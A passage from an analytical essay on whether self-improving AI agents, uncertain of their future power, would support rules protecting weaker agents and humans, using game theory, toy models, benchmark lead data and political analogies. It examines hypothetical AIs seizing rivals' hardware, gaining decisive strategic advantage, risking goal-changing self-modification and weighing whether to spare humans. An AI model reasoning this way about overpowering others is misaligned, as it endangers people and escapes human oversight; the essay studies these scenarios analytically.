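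The trouble starts when the prizes differ, as in a new version where A wins an ice cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. If the coins don't match, B wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which player showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. If A forecasts that B will almost certainly play tails, A's best reply is to play tails. But if B is also a good forecaster, it expects this and plays heads, so A's forecast was wrong. The same problem arises with any pair of forecasts that gives each player one clearly best move. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

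A rational player chooses at random only when its two moves are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will play heads, and u is B's utility, the two moves are worth the same only if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

The left side is the value of playing heads, and the right side is the value of playing tails. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation is zero. So on any given day, at least one player is forecasting badly.

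James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about today's prize. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and they place no restriction on what the players believe at the start or how they learn. A player learns to predict, in their sense, if the average squared error of its daily forecasts goes to zero:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - q_t)^2 = 0$$

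Here p_t is the probability the player assigns to the other playing heads on day t, and q_t is the probability with which the other actually intends to play heads. A player can make some bad forecasts and still pass, as long as the bad forecasts become rare enough.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount, known only to the player who receives that payoff. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves, with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other's behaviour.

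This result goes further than the theorems about programs because it limits probabilistic forecasts as well as exact ones. The player that fails to learn keeps assigning substantial probability to moves that its rival has already ruled out.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful result in 1993, proving that players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and estimates that probability from past play. Each player's best reply will almost always be heads for certain or tails for certain, and will switch as the estimate changes, so neither player is using a strategy that the other considered possible.

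The theorem doesn't cover players who can read each other's programs, since its players learn only from moves. Like Wolpert's theorem about pairs of inference devices, it also allows one of the two players to predict well. Many situations are also unlike matching pennies, such as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and both want to be predictable.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Karl Popper argued that no rational or scientific method can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no such method can predict how knowledge will grow. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes this argument from Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and he rejected theories, such as Marx's, that claimed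 to supply one.

The second premise is the important one, and Popper's short defence of it is that we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. If A could work out today the algorithm that B will discover next year, A would already have the algorithm. Popper admitted that this remark wasn't a proof but claimed to have one elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

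McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon run out of food. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population, and the mass starvation he expected didn't come. A forecast can also become false because it adds to what people know. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices to prevent the collapse.

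The step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history holds only for the parts of history that depend on what the discoveries turn out to be, although McDonough thinks the step is straightforward. A can expect B to find a faster algorithm within a year without knowing the algorithm, just as an onlooker can expect a chess program to find a winning move without knowing the move. If A has a thousand times as much hardware for research as B, it can reasonably expect to discover more, although it can't say what. Popper didn't think he had ruled out every social prediction. He accepted that economists, for example, can sometimes say what will happen under specified conditions.

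Popper's remarks about trends are more damaging to A's forecasts of its standing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper thought science can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Modern society isn't like that, and a group of agents that keep redesigning themselves would be even less like it. If A has improved faster than B for ten years, that is a trend, not a law. It can reverse when the conditions behind it change, and a single discovery by B might change them.

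### Prediction horizons

Some systems are hard to predict even when nobody in them is trying to outwit anyone. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing without friction between three discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, and by then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. A more intelligent player couldn't do better, because the geometry is easy and the only obstacle is that nobody can place the ball more precisely than to within an atom's width.

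The time beyond which a forecast's error exceeds a chosen tolerance is its prediction horizon. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, ε is the forecaster's error about the starting conditions, and δ is the largest error it will accept. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which errors grow, so an error multiplies by e^λ in each unit of time. C is a constant that depends on the system, and the logarithm is natural. The formula comes from setting the error at time T, Cεe^(λT), equal to δ and solving for T. For the pinball, with time measured in bounces, λ is log 5, or about 1.6. If δ is 2 cm, ε is the size of an atom and C is 1, the horizon is 11.9 bounces.

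Better measurement adds little because the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. If λ is 1 per day, each thousandfold gain in the precision of the starting conditions extends the horizon by log 1,000, or about 6.9 days. Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever a system is chaotic. Their main example is the weather, where simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local historical climate.

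Ganguly claims that no agent can compute its prediction horizon, or how far ahead it can predict, for every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch. It relates the problem to the halting problem and to Gödel's theorems but doesn't show how to turn a question about halting into one about a horizon. Ganguly's inequality for the growth of errors puts an upper limit on the horizon, so there are only finitely many time steps to check. The difficulty might lie in checking infinitely many starting states, or in finding λ and C, but the sketch doesn't establish that either is impossible. Even if no agent can compute its horizon for every chaotic environment, A could still compute it for a particular one, as the pinball example shows.

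Nobody knows λ for a contest among agents like A and B, or whether such a contest would be chaotic. Even if it were, A might still be able to forecast averages. Heninger and Johnson note that for relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable long after particular events become unpredictable. For example, nobody can say today which days next July will be wet in London, but London will almost certainly have more wet days that month than Cairo.

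They describe two exceptions, and a contest among self-improving agents could be an example of either. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can behave in several different ways depending on how it starts. If one successful rewrite can change how fast an agent improves from then on, A may learn little about the next decade from its past average.

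### Knowing who will win without knowing how

In a variant of the dollar version of matching pennies, A wins $3 when the pennies match and still loses $1 when they don't. If A tosses a fair coin every day, it gains $1 a day on average whatever B does, and after 1,000 days it will almost certainly be between $800 and $1,200 ahead. Foster and Young's theorem applies to this game too, after small random changes to the payoffs. So two rational players could never manage to predict each other's moves and yet both know who would end up richer. Foster and Young make a similar point about onlookers. If each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as it has so far, and plays accordingly, the long-run frequencies settle at the equilibrium even though the daily forecasts stay bad.

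A toy model shows how much uncertainty about standing step 4 requires. Measure A's lead over B in doublings, so that A's score of 100 against B's 50 is a lead L of 1. Suppose the lead drifts by μ doublings a year, and random shocks also push it up and down with volatility σ. After T years, the lead then follows a normal distribution with mean L + μT and standard deviation σ√T. The chance that A is behind at that time is

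$$P(\text{behind at } T) = \Phi\left(-\frac{L+\mu T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses L = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Drift μ, in doublings a year | Behind after 4 years | Behind after 16 years | Behind at some time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (A improves faster) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| 0 (equal rates) | 16% | 31% | 100% |
| −0.25 (B improves faster) | 50% | 93% | 100% |

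With no drift, A's present lead matters less over time, and its chance of being behind slowly approaches one half. With a drift of 0.25 in A's favour, the chance of being behind at a given date eventually falls for later dates, because steady gains outgrow the shocks. But A still has a 13.5% chance of falling behind at some time, given by e^(−2μL/σ²). Most of this risk comes early, with a 9% chance of falling behind in the first four years. If B could destroy A during even a brief period in front, the relevant figures are those in the last column of the table.

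If the volatility is reduced to 0.1 and the drift is set back to zero, A still can't predict the path of its lead, but its chance of being behind is about one in 3.5 million after four years and 0.6% after 16. Every theorem about prediction could be true of A, and A would still have almost no reason to expect to be the weaker party within that time. So the theorems don't imply step 4, which also requires either shocks that are large compared with A's lead or real doubt about the drift.

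Doubt about the drift matters more as A looks further ahead. Suppose A gives equal chances to drifts of 0.25 and −0.25. Its chance of being behind is 26% after four years and 47% after 16. If A is instead 90% sure that the drift is in its favour, the figure after 16 years is about 10%. Over very long periods, A's chance of being behind approaches the probability it gives to B being the faster improver. Popper's warning about trends supports the insurance argument because it gives A a reason not to set that probability too low just because A has improved faster so far. The measured overconfidence of present AI systems is another reason, if A's forecasts are similarly overconfident.

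An agent can also be behind without being weak. One with 90% of its strongest rival's power may need little protection. With no drift and σ back at 0.5, A has a 31% chance of being behind B after 16 years, but only a 2.3% chance of having an eighth of B's score or less. The insurance argument depends on the probability that an agent becomes weak in a way that a protective rule would help with, which can be much smaller than the probability that it loses first place.

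Agents can also make the contest more volatile by accepting changes they can't prove correct. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races*, such changes can alter an AI's goals, and competing AIs will probably take that risk to win, although they might be better than people at negotiating a compromise.

In the toy model, an agent that is behind can raise its chance of getting ahead by taking risks, even if they bring no gain on average. With no drift, B has a 16% chance of being ahead after four years. If B makes riskier changes that double the volatility to 1, its chance rises to 31%. If those changes also set B back by a tenth of a doubling a year on average, its chance is still 24%. A rival with little to lose can therefore make A's lead less secure by taking risks. But the riskier changes may also change B's aims, in which case the successor that overtakes A will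 pursue different ones.

### One dominant agent or a changing lead

The toy model treats the drift as fixed, although the size of the lead may affect it. People who expect one agent to dominate think that capability helps an agent to acquire more capability, so a lead will tend to widen. Whether it does depends on how the rate of improvement changes as an agent gets better. In another toy model, an agent with score x improves at the rate

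$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^p$$

where a is the same for every agent and p determines the returns to capability. If A starts at 100 and B at 50, these are B's scores by the time A reaches 1,000.

| Returns to capability | B's score when A reaches 1,000 | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 91 | 11 times |
| p = 1 | 500 | 2 times |
| p = ½ | 823 | 1.2 times |

The leader pulls away when p is above 1, while the others catch up in relative terms, though they never overtake, when p is below 1. With p = 2, A's score would become infinite in a finite time, so this model can hold only until something else limits A's growth. While it holds, shocks matter less and less, and an agent far enough ahead can be confident of staying there. Step 4 might then be true of A early in the contest and false a few years later.

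In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. He argued that if an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, it would probably finish before its closest rival began, but if the process took decades, several AIs would probably go through it at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay says it is unclear whether countries racing to build AI could realistically hope for such an advantage, but that the prospect is plausible enough to affect what they do.

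The opposing view is that the lead will keep passing from one agent to another. B can copy A's methods, which may take much less work than inventing them, and trailing agents have reason to gamble. Heninger and Johnson's work on chaos suggests another reason, which is that where no agent can predict events well, one that is far ahead in intelligence may gain only a little more control over them. A leader could still act to hold its rivals back, which neither toy model includes.

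Benchmark scores give some evidence of how long leads last among the companies that now develop AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its July 2026 count, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to take the lead, from February 2024 to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that these figures can be read as evidence of how exceptional GPT-4 was at its release or of how much competition has increased since.

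The count may make leads look less stable than they are, because it ranks models by their estimated scores, however small the difference. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, although the uncertainty on each score spanned more than ten points. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, so its list isn't quite what an observer would have seen at the time.

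More importantly, the count tracks models, and a developer often replaces its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days without a break. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro as the leader, and GPT-5 Pro then replaced GPT-5. If the companies are the competing agents, OpenAI's rank didn't change in any of these cases. A self-improving agent that replaces itself with a better successor is more like the company than the model.

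The leading country hasn't changed since 2023. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index in that time came from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have also stayed behind, by an average of four months since January 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate. So over the same few years, the lead has changed often, occasionally or never, depending on which competitors one compares.

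These figures are weak evidence about A and B. The index measures how well models do on tests, not how much power they have to achieve their goals. The companies also hire each other's staff, read many of the same papers and buy chips from some of the same suppliers, which helps those behind catch up. Self-improving agents might guard their methods more closely, or find it easier to copy one another's programs.

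A constant time lag could also correspond to a much larger gap in scores if agents improve faster. Suppose B follows the same path as A, seven months later. If A's score doubles every year, it is always about 1.5 times B's. If it doubles every month, it is always 128 times B's.

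## When uncertainty about standing makes it worth protecting others

A may lose more than it gains by supporting a protective rule, even if it has a real chance of ending up weak. Let p be the chance that A is weak later, c what A gives up by protecting others while it is strong, and b the loss A avoids if the rule protects it while it is weak. As before, q is how much A's support now raises the chance that the rule protects A later.

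If A ends up weak, its support will have saved it qb on average. If A stays strong, it will have paid c and got nothing back. Support therefore pays when

$$p\,q\,b > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose p is 0.05, b is 100 and c is 1. The left side is then 5q and the right side is 0.95, so q must exceed 0.19. A's support has to raise its chance of protection by more than 19 percentage points, but in the earlier example it raised that chance by only five.

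The next table uses the same b and c, but p comes from the toy model of A's lead after 16 years, with both agents improving at equal rates.

| What counts as being weak | p | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Being behind B, with large shocks | 31% | 0.02 |
| Having at most an eighth of B's score, with large shocks | 2.3% | 0.42 |
| Being behind B, with small shocks | 0.6% | 1.66 |

Since q can't be more than 1, A has no reason to support the rule in the last case, however much influence it has.

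c has to include everything A loses over the whole period of restraint. If A loses 1 unit a year by protecting others for 16 years, c is 16, and a 5% chance of weakness is no longer enough to make protection worthwhile at any value of q. But b may be much larger than 100, because a strong agent could destroy an unprotected one. If b is 10,000 and c is 1, q only needs to exceed 0.0019.

The ratio of b to c also depends on what A wants. If a little hardware is enough for most of A's goals, losing everything would hurt A far more than taking B's hardware would help it. But if A values every unit of hardware equally, and could lose 100 units or take 50, then even with q at 1, protecting B would save A 5 units in expectation and make it forgo 47.5.

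### Why one agent's influence is usually small

Suppose each agent has one vote and the rule survives if a majority back it. A's vote then changes the outcome only if the other agents split evenly. The table gives the chance of an even split. This chance equals A's q if the rule always protects the weak when it survives and they are never protected when it fails.

| Number of agents | Each other agent is 50% likely to back the rule | Each other agent is 60% likely to back the rule |
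|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.03 | about 3 in 100 billion |

With five agents, q is well above 0.19, but with 101 agents it is too small, even when the vote is as close as possible.

A is stronger than the others, so its support may count for more than one vote today. But A will need protection later, when other agents are strong and its own vote counts for little.

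A can increase its influence by making its support conditional on the other agents' support. Suppose the rule takes effect only if all five agents sign it, and raises each agent's chance of protection from 30% to 90%. Once the other four have signed, A's signature increases every agent's chance of protection, including its own, by 60 percentage points.

Requiring every agent to sign works badly in large groups, because a single refusal blocks the rule. If each agent independently signs with a probability of 99%, five agents will all sign about 95% of the time, but 1,001 agents will all sign only about once in 23,000 attempts. A large group therefore has to adopt the rule despite some refusals, which makes each signature matter less.

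### Imagined ignorance and real ignorance

The idea that people would choose fairer rules if they didn't know their own place in society is older than the insurance argument. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in the society they chose would pick the one with the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents and aims in life. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to their positions, and would therefore try to make the worst position as good as possible.

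Harsanyi and Rawls can disagree about a protective rule. The numbers below are utilities for five agents.

| | Strongest | Middle three, each | Weakest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| With the rule | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 |

Harsanyi's chooser rejects the rule because it lowers the average. Rawls's chooser accepts it because the weakest agent gets 30 instead of nothing.

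Both of them were asking what would be fair, so they only needed to imagine the ignorance. An agent that knows it will stay strong can follow their argument and still ask why it should ignore what it knows. The insurance argument has to persuade an agent that doesn't care about fairness, so it works only if the agent is actually uncertain about its future standing.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described real ignorance of this kind in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A constitution governs many decisions over many years, and nobody can foresee whether they will be on the winning side of each one. Self-interested people may therefore agree on rules that protect the losing side. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into clear groups if one group has a predictable advantage. An agent with a secure lead is in the same position as the advantaged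 group.

Their theory also gives each person a lot of influence. They assume that people adopt a constitution unanimously, so anyone can block it. A group of self-improving agents would have to create a similar rule before it could rely on the theory's conclusion.

### Politicians who may lose the next election

Governments sometimes create independent courts that can overrule them. According to the insurance theory of judicial independence, they do this because they may soon be in opposition and want the courts to protect them then. Tom Ginsburg developed the theory in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), using the constitutional courts of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. He also tested it in Eastern Europe. A party that dominates the legislature has less reason to fear losing power, so his *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* compares the design of each country's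 court with the strength of its largest party.

The broadest test covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) compared several explanations for why countries let courts strike down laws, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for countries copying their neighbours. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove these decisions.

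The pattern also appears in autocracies. In *The Case for Independent Courts*, Davis (2025) estimated each regime's risk of losing power in a given year, using only facts that its leaders could observe. Courts were more independent where this risk was higher, even after allowing for economic development and the age of the regime.

These studies concern p, the chance of losing power. The theory also requires that courts protect leaders after they lose power. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, tested this using leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004, and found that those from countries with more independent courts were significantly more likely to escape punishment. None of this evidence is experimental, so something else about these countries could explain both their politics and their courts.

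Some researchers think that fear of losing power can have the opposite effect. Maria Popova argues in her chapter *Judges and Politicians* that political competition makes courts less independent in regimes between democracy and autocracy, because a weak government needs obedient judges more than a strong one does. Her evidence comes from about a thousand lower-court decisions in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004. Ukraine had more political competition, and its government put more pressure on the courts. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* reports that competition strengthens courts in advanced democracies but weakens them in developing ones.

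Political competition could also help courts even when the government doesn't fear losing office. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, by Boston and colleagues, models a legislature divided among many parties. In the model, the divided legislature has trouble passing laws, which gives courts more room to intervene whatever the government's chance of losing power.

Parties may also stop supporting a court when they learn their relative standing. When Italians wrote their constitution after the Second World War, the Christian Democrats wanted a constitutional court and the Communists and Socialists opposed it. The Christian Democrats then won the 1948 election and delayed setting up the court, which didn't start work until 1956. The left, now in opposition, began pushing for it.

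A later government can also cancel the insurance. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes how the Hungarian government changed the composition and powers of a constitutional court that had repeatedly ruled against it, and how the Polish government used new appointment rules and refused to publish some of its court's decisions. In Bolivia, the constitutional court itself set aside the 2009 constitution's limit on how long a president could stay in office, in a 2017 decision that let Evo Morales run again.

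The evidence suggests that uncertainty about power can lead self-interested people to protect their opponents, at least in established democracies. But the conditions for this are unusually good in politics. A large party may have close to an even chance of losing the next election, and often only two or three parties have to agree on a constitution, so p and q can both be high.

### Precedent

Suppose 101 equally powerful agents obey a law against taking one another's hardware. Any 51 of them could rob the other 50, but doing so would show everyone that such a coalition can succeed. Next, 26 of the 51 could rob the remaining 25, and then 14 of those 26 could rob the other 12. If each coalition forms at random, a member of the first one has a 27% chance of staying on the winning side through the next two rounds. An agent that foresees this has reason not to join the first robbery, even if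 joining would be profitable.

The organisers also have to approach many agents before they have a majority, and any of those agents could report them. A few agents might be sure they will always be on the winning side, but they would still have to recruit others who aren't sure.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses this reasoning to argue that AIs would have a selfish reason to respect the property of weaker parties, including humans. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. His example of such a collapse is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and seized crops from peasants.

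On this view, property rights protect even those who have nothing to sell, because robbing them makes everyone else's property less secure. Of the arguments here, this one is closest to the insurance argument, since each strong agent holds back for fear of being the next victim.

This argument is weaker when the victims of a robbery clearly differ from everyone who remains, because the robbery may not frighten anyone else. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. People then bought much of it from the Crown, evidently expecting to keep it. They weren't monks, so they had little reason to think the Crown would take their land too. Much weaker beings could similarly be left unprotected if they obviously differ from everyone else.

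Assadi accepts that agents might settle on a different rule, such as one that gives property rights only to AIs, or only to agents that are exceptionally good at coordinating. A single dominant AI would need no such rule. He gives a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that one of them might become dominant. In most other cases, he expects AIs to join the human economy gradually and so come to depend on its property rules.

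A has much influence through precedent only if its choice decides whether a robbery happens. In the group of five, A can seize B's hardware without help, so its restraint would prevent the precedent. Among 101 equal agents, another agent could usually take A's place in the coalition.

### Reputation

B may treat A well once A is weak because C, D and E are watching. This rewards A's earlier restraint only if they judge B by whom it attacks as well as by whether it attacks. They might, for example, refuse to deal with an agent that robs a peaceful neighbour but forgive one that robs a former robber. A's record of restraint would then help protect A even after A had lost its power.

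Assadi gives a historical example of the harm done by a bad reputation. In the 1830s Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and forced them off their land. According to Assadi, other tribes then found it much harder to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse. Yet this harm didn't deter Jackson, and the Cherokees didn't get their land back.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib says that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and less well between strangers in a complex economy. Reputation would therefore suit five agents sharing a supply of hardware, but self-improvement makes an agent's record less informative. If A's successor has a different program, C can infer little from A's past restraint about how the successor will behave, and C may not care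 much if B attacks the successor.

### Trade and law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a series of games to ask which legal rights would keep humans and AIs from attacking each other. Their first game has the same payoffs for both sides, so it can also describe A and B. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B attacks | B leaves A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
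| A leaves B alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of a possible 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein next give the AIs some basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans can still make the AIs work for them. If the AIs obey, they now get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so the two sides stay at peace, though on poor terms for the AIs.

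A small change in the payoffs can end this peace. Suppose attacking a side that doesn't fight back is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them, so together they need more than 4,000 but have only 3,999 to share. The protections also take from one side whatever they give the other, so the side that grants them is tempted to withdraw them, especially if it expects the other to overtake it. A protective rule between A and B would have the same problem, because it also takes from the strong to give to the weak.

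Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could then enforce small trades that benefit both sides, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. They couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. In their model, a trade earns each side 3, while an attack earns the attacker 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

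The calculation values distant trades as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades would be enough. If A values each trade 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, A could discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet that condition, so it isn't especially demanding. However, a chance that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, and trade could end if one side becomes strong enough to stop needing the other.

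Even when agents can trade, both may still attack, since an agent that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If the whole series of trades is worth 6,000, A should trade only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to trade, but a 17% chance is enough if the series is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving each side a reason to expect the other to trade.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they only cover trade between people, who all have labour to sell.

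A weak agent might still have something to sell to an agent that is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so it can use its chips for something more valuable.

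The trade argument works only if the weak party doesn't use up whatever the strong one is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but an AI short of energy might prefer to let them starve. This is a serious problem for A and B, which run on the same fixed supply of hardware. If A gets more out of every unit of hardware than B does, it gains more by taking B's hardware than by leaving it with B and trading. Trade may therefore protect humans better than it protects one AI from another.

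There is also an argument that advanced AIs wouldn't need law at all. In *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture in a University of Oxford series on ethics and law, the speaker argued that rules are valuable to people because people process limited information, are biased, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

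This may be true of rules that serve as shortcuts for limited minds. But law also restrains agents with conflicting aims, and greater intelligence doesn't remove the conflict. Assadi points out that two perfectly rational agents can fail to reach a deal because each has private information, or because neither can bind its future self to it. The matching-pennies theorem suggests a similar difficulty, since perfectly rational rivals may never learn to predict each other.

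### Commitments that others can check

A could try to overcome the problem of trust by letting B read its program. Suppose A and B each run a program that follows the protective rule towards any agent it can prove will follow the rule in return. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and five colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that programs like these will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will.

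Let φ be the statement that A and B both follow the rule. If φ has a proof, each program can find it and learn that the other will follow the rule, so both follow it and φ is true. A and B can prove this implication by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, φ therefore has a proof, so A and B can trust each other, even though the same theorem made it hard for A to trust its successor.

Such a commitment could make q very large. B can get A's protection only by adopting the rule, so A's support gives B a direct reason to support the rule too.

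The proof requires programs that the agents can analyse. Assadi doubts that sharing code would do much for AIs like today's, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also considers "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the bot, and a weaker, less sophisticated party might be unable to find it, even though that party needs the treaty most.

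B's proof also covers just A's current program, but the insurance argument works only if the rule lasts until A is weak. A and B would have to commit all their successors to the rule as well, and each would need evidence that the other was running the program it had shown.

### Treating similar agents' choices as linked

If B runs an exact copy of A's program on the same inputs, it will make the same choice as A. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that equally rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate for a similar reason. Each can expect the others to reason the same way, so probably either all of them will cooperate or none will.

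Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that whichever agent is strong in 16 years will decide the same way A decides now, and a 70% chance that its decision will be unrelated. If A treats its own choice as evidence about the other agent's, supporting the rule raises A's estimate of its chance of protection by 30 percentage points. This exceeds the threshold of 0.19, even if the two agents never communicate.

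Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to act. Under evidential decision theory, A should count everything its choice would indicate, while under causal decision theory it should count only what its choice would cause. If A's choice has no effect on the other agent, q is 0.3 on the evidential view and zero on the causal view. Assadi calls the importance of this kind of coordination quite unclear.

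The link can also fail when the agents are in different positions. Suppose B is the strong agent in 16 years and has only a 2% chance of becoming weak again. With the same values of b and c, B should support the rule only if q is above 0.49. If q is 0.3 for both agents, A would support the rule today, but B would abandon it by the same reasoning.

Some decision theorists would reply that B should follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew it would be strong. B could then still reward A's support. But B would have to ignore what it knows about its own position, as people do behind Rawls's veil, and the insurance argument was supposed to work without requiring any agent to do that.

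## Who the protection would cover

An agent that backs a protective rule only to insure itself will want the rule to cover any position it might end up in. A could end up with half of B's power, or a tenth of it, but it is much harder to see how A could become as weak as a human or a hen. Bukatin hopes for a rule that protects every sentient being, so his argument needs a reason for A to protect beings far weaker than A expects to become.

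### How far down the rule would reach

Suppose the rule has a cut-off, k, which is the level of power below which it no longer protects anyone, and suppose A can choose k. Each time A lowers the cut-off a little, it has to spare a few more weak beings while it is strong. In return, the rule protects A in a few more of the outcomes where A itself ends up weak. If each further unit costs A an average of c, and protection saves it b when it needs it, A should keep lowering the cut-off until

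$$c = f(k)\,b$$

where f(k) is the probability density of A's own future standing at k, or roughly the chance that A ends up within a band one unit wide around k. This takes q as 1, so A's support is certain to secure its protection. If b is 100 times c, A stops where that chance has fallen to one in 100.

The answer depends on the shape of f. The table compares a normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much more frequent extreme outcomes.

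| b/c | Normal cut-off, in standard deviations below the mean | Cauchy cut-off, in scale units below the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 56 |

Making protection a hundred times more valuable barely moves the cut-off under a normal distribution, but multiplies it by ten under a Cauchy distribution. Normal outcomes fall at least 5.6 standard deviations below the mean about once in 90 million times, while Cauchy outcomes fall at least 5.6 units below the centre nearly 6% of the time.

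In the toy model of A's lead, with equal rates of improvement and large shocks, the lead after 16 years has a mean of one doubling and a standard deviation of two doublings. If b/c is 100, A would want the rule to cover any agent with at least a 22nd of B's power. If b/c is 10,000, that minimum falls to about a 140th.

Suppose humans have about a millionth of B's power, which is 20 halvings. For A to include them as insurance, b/c would have to be about 2 × 10²⁴. If the curve is instead a Cauchy curve with the same centre and a scale unit of two doublings, a b/c of 350 is enough.

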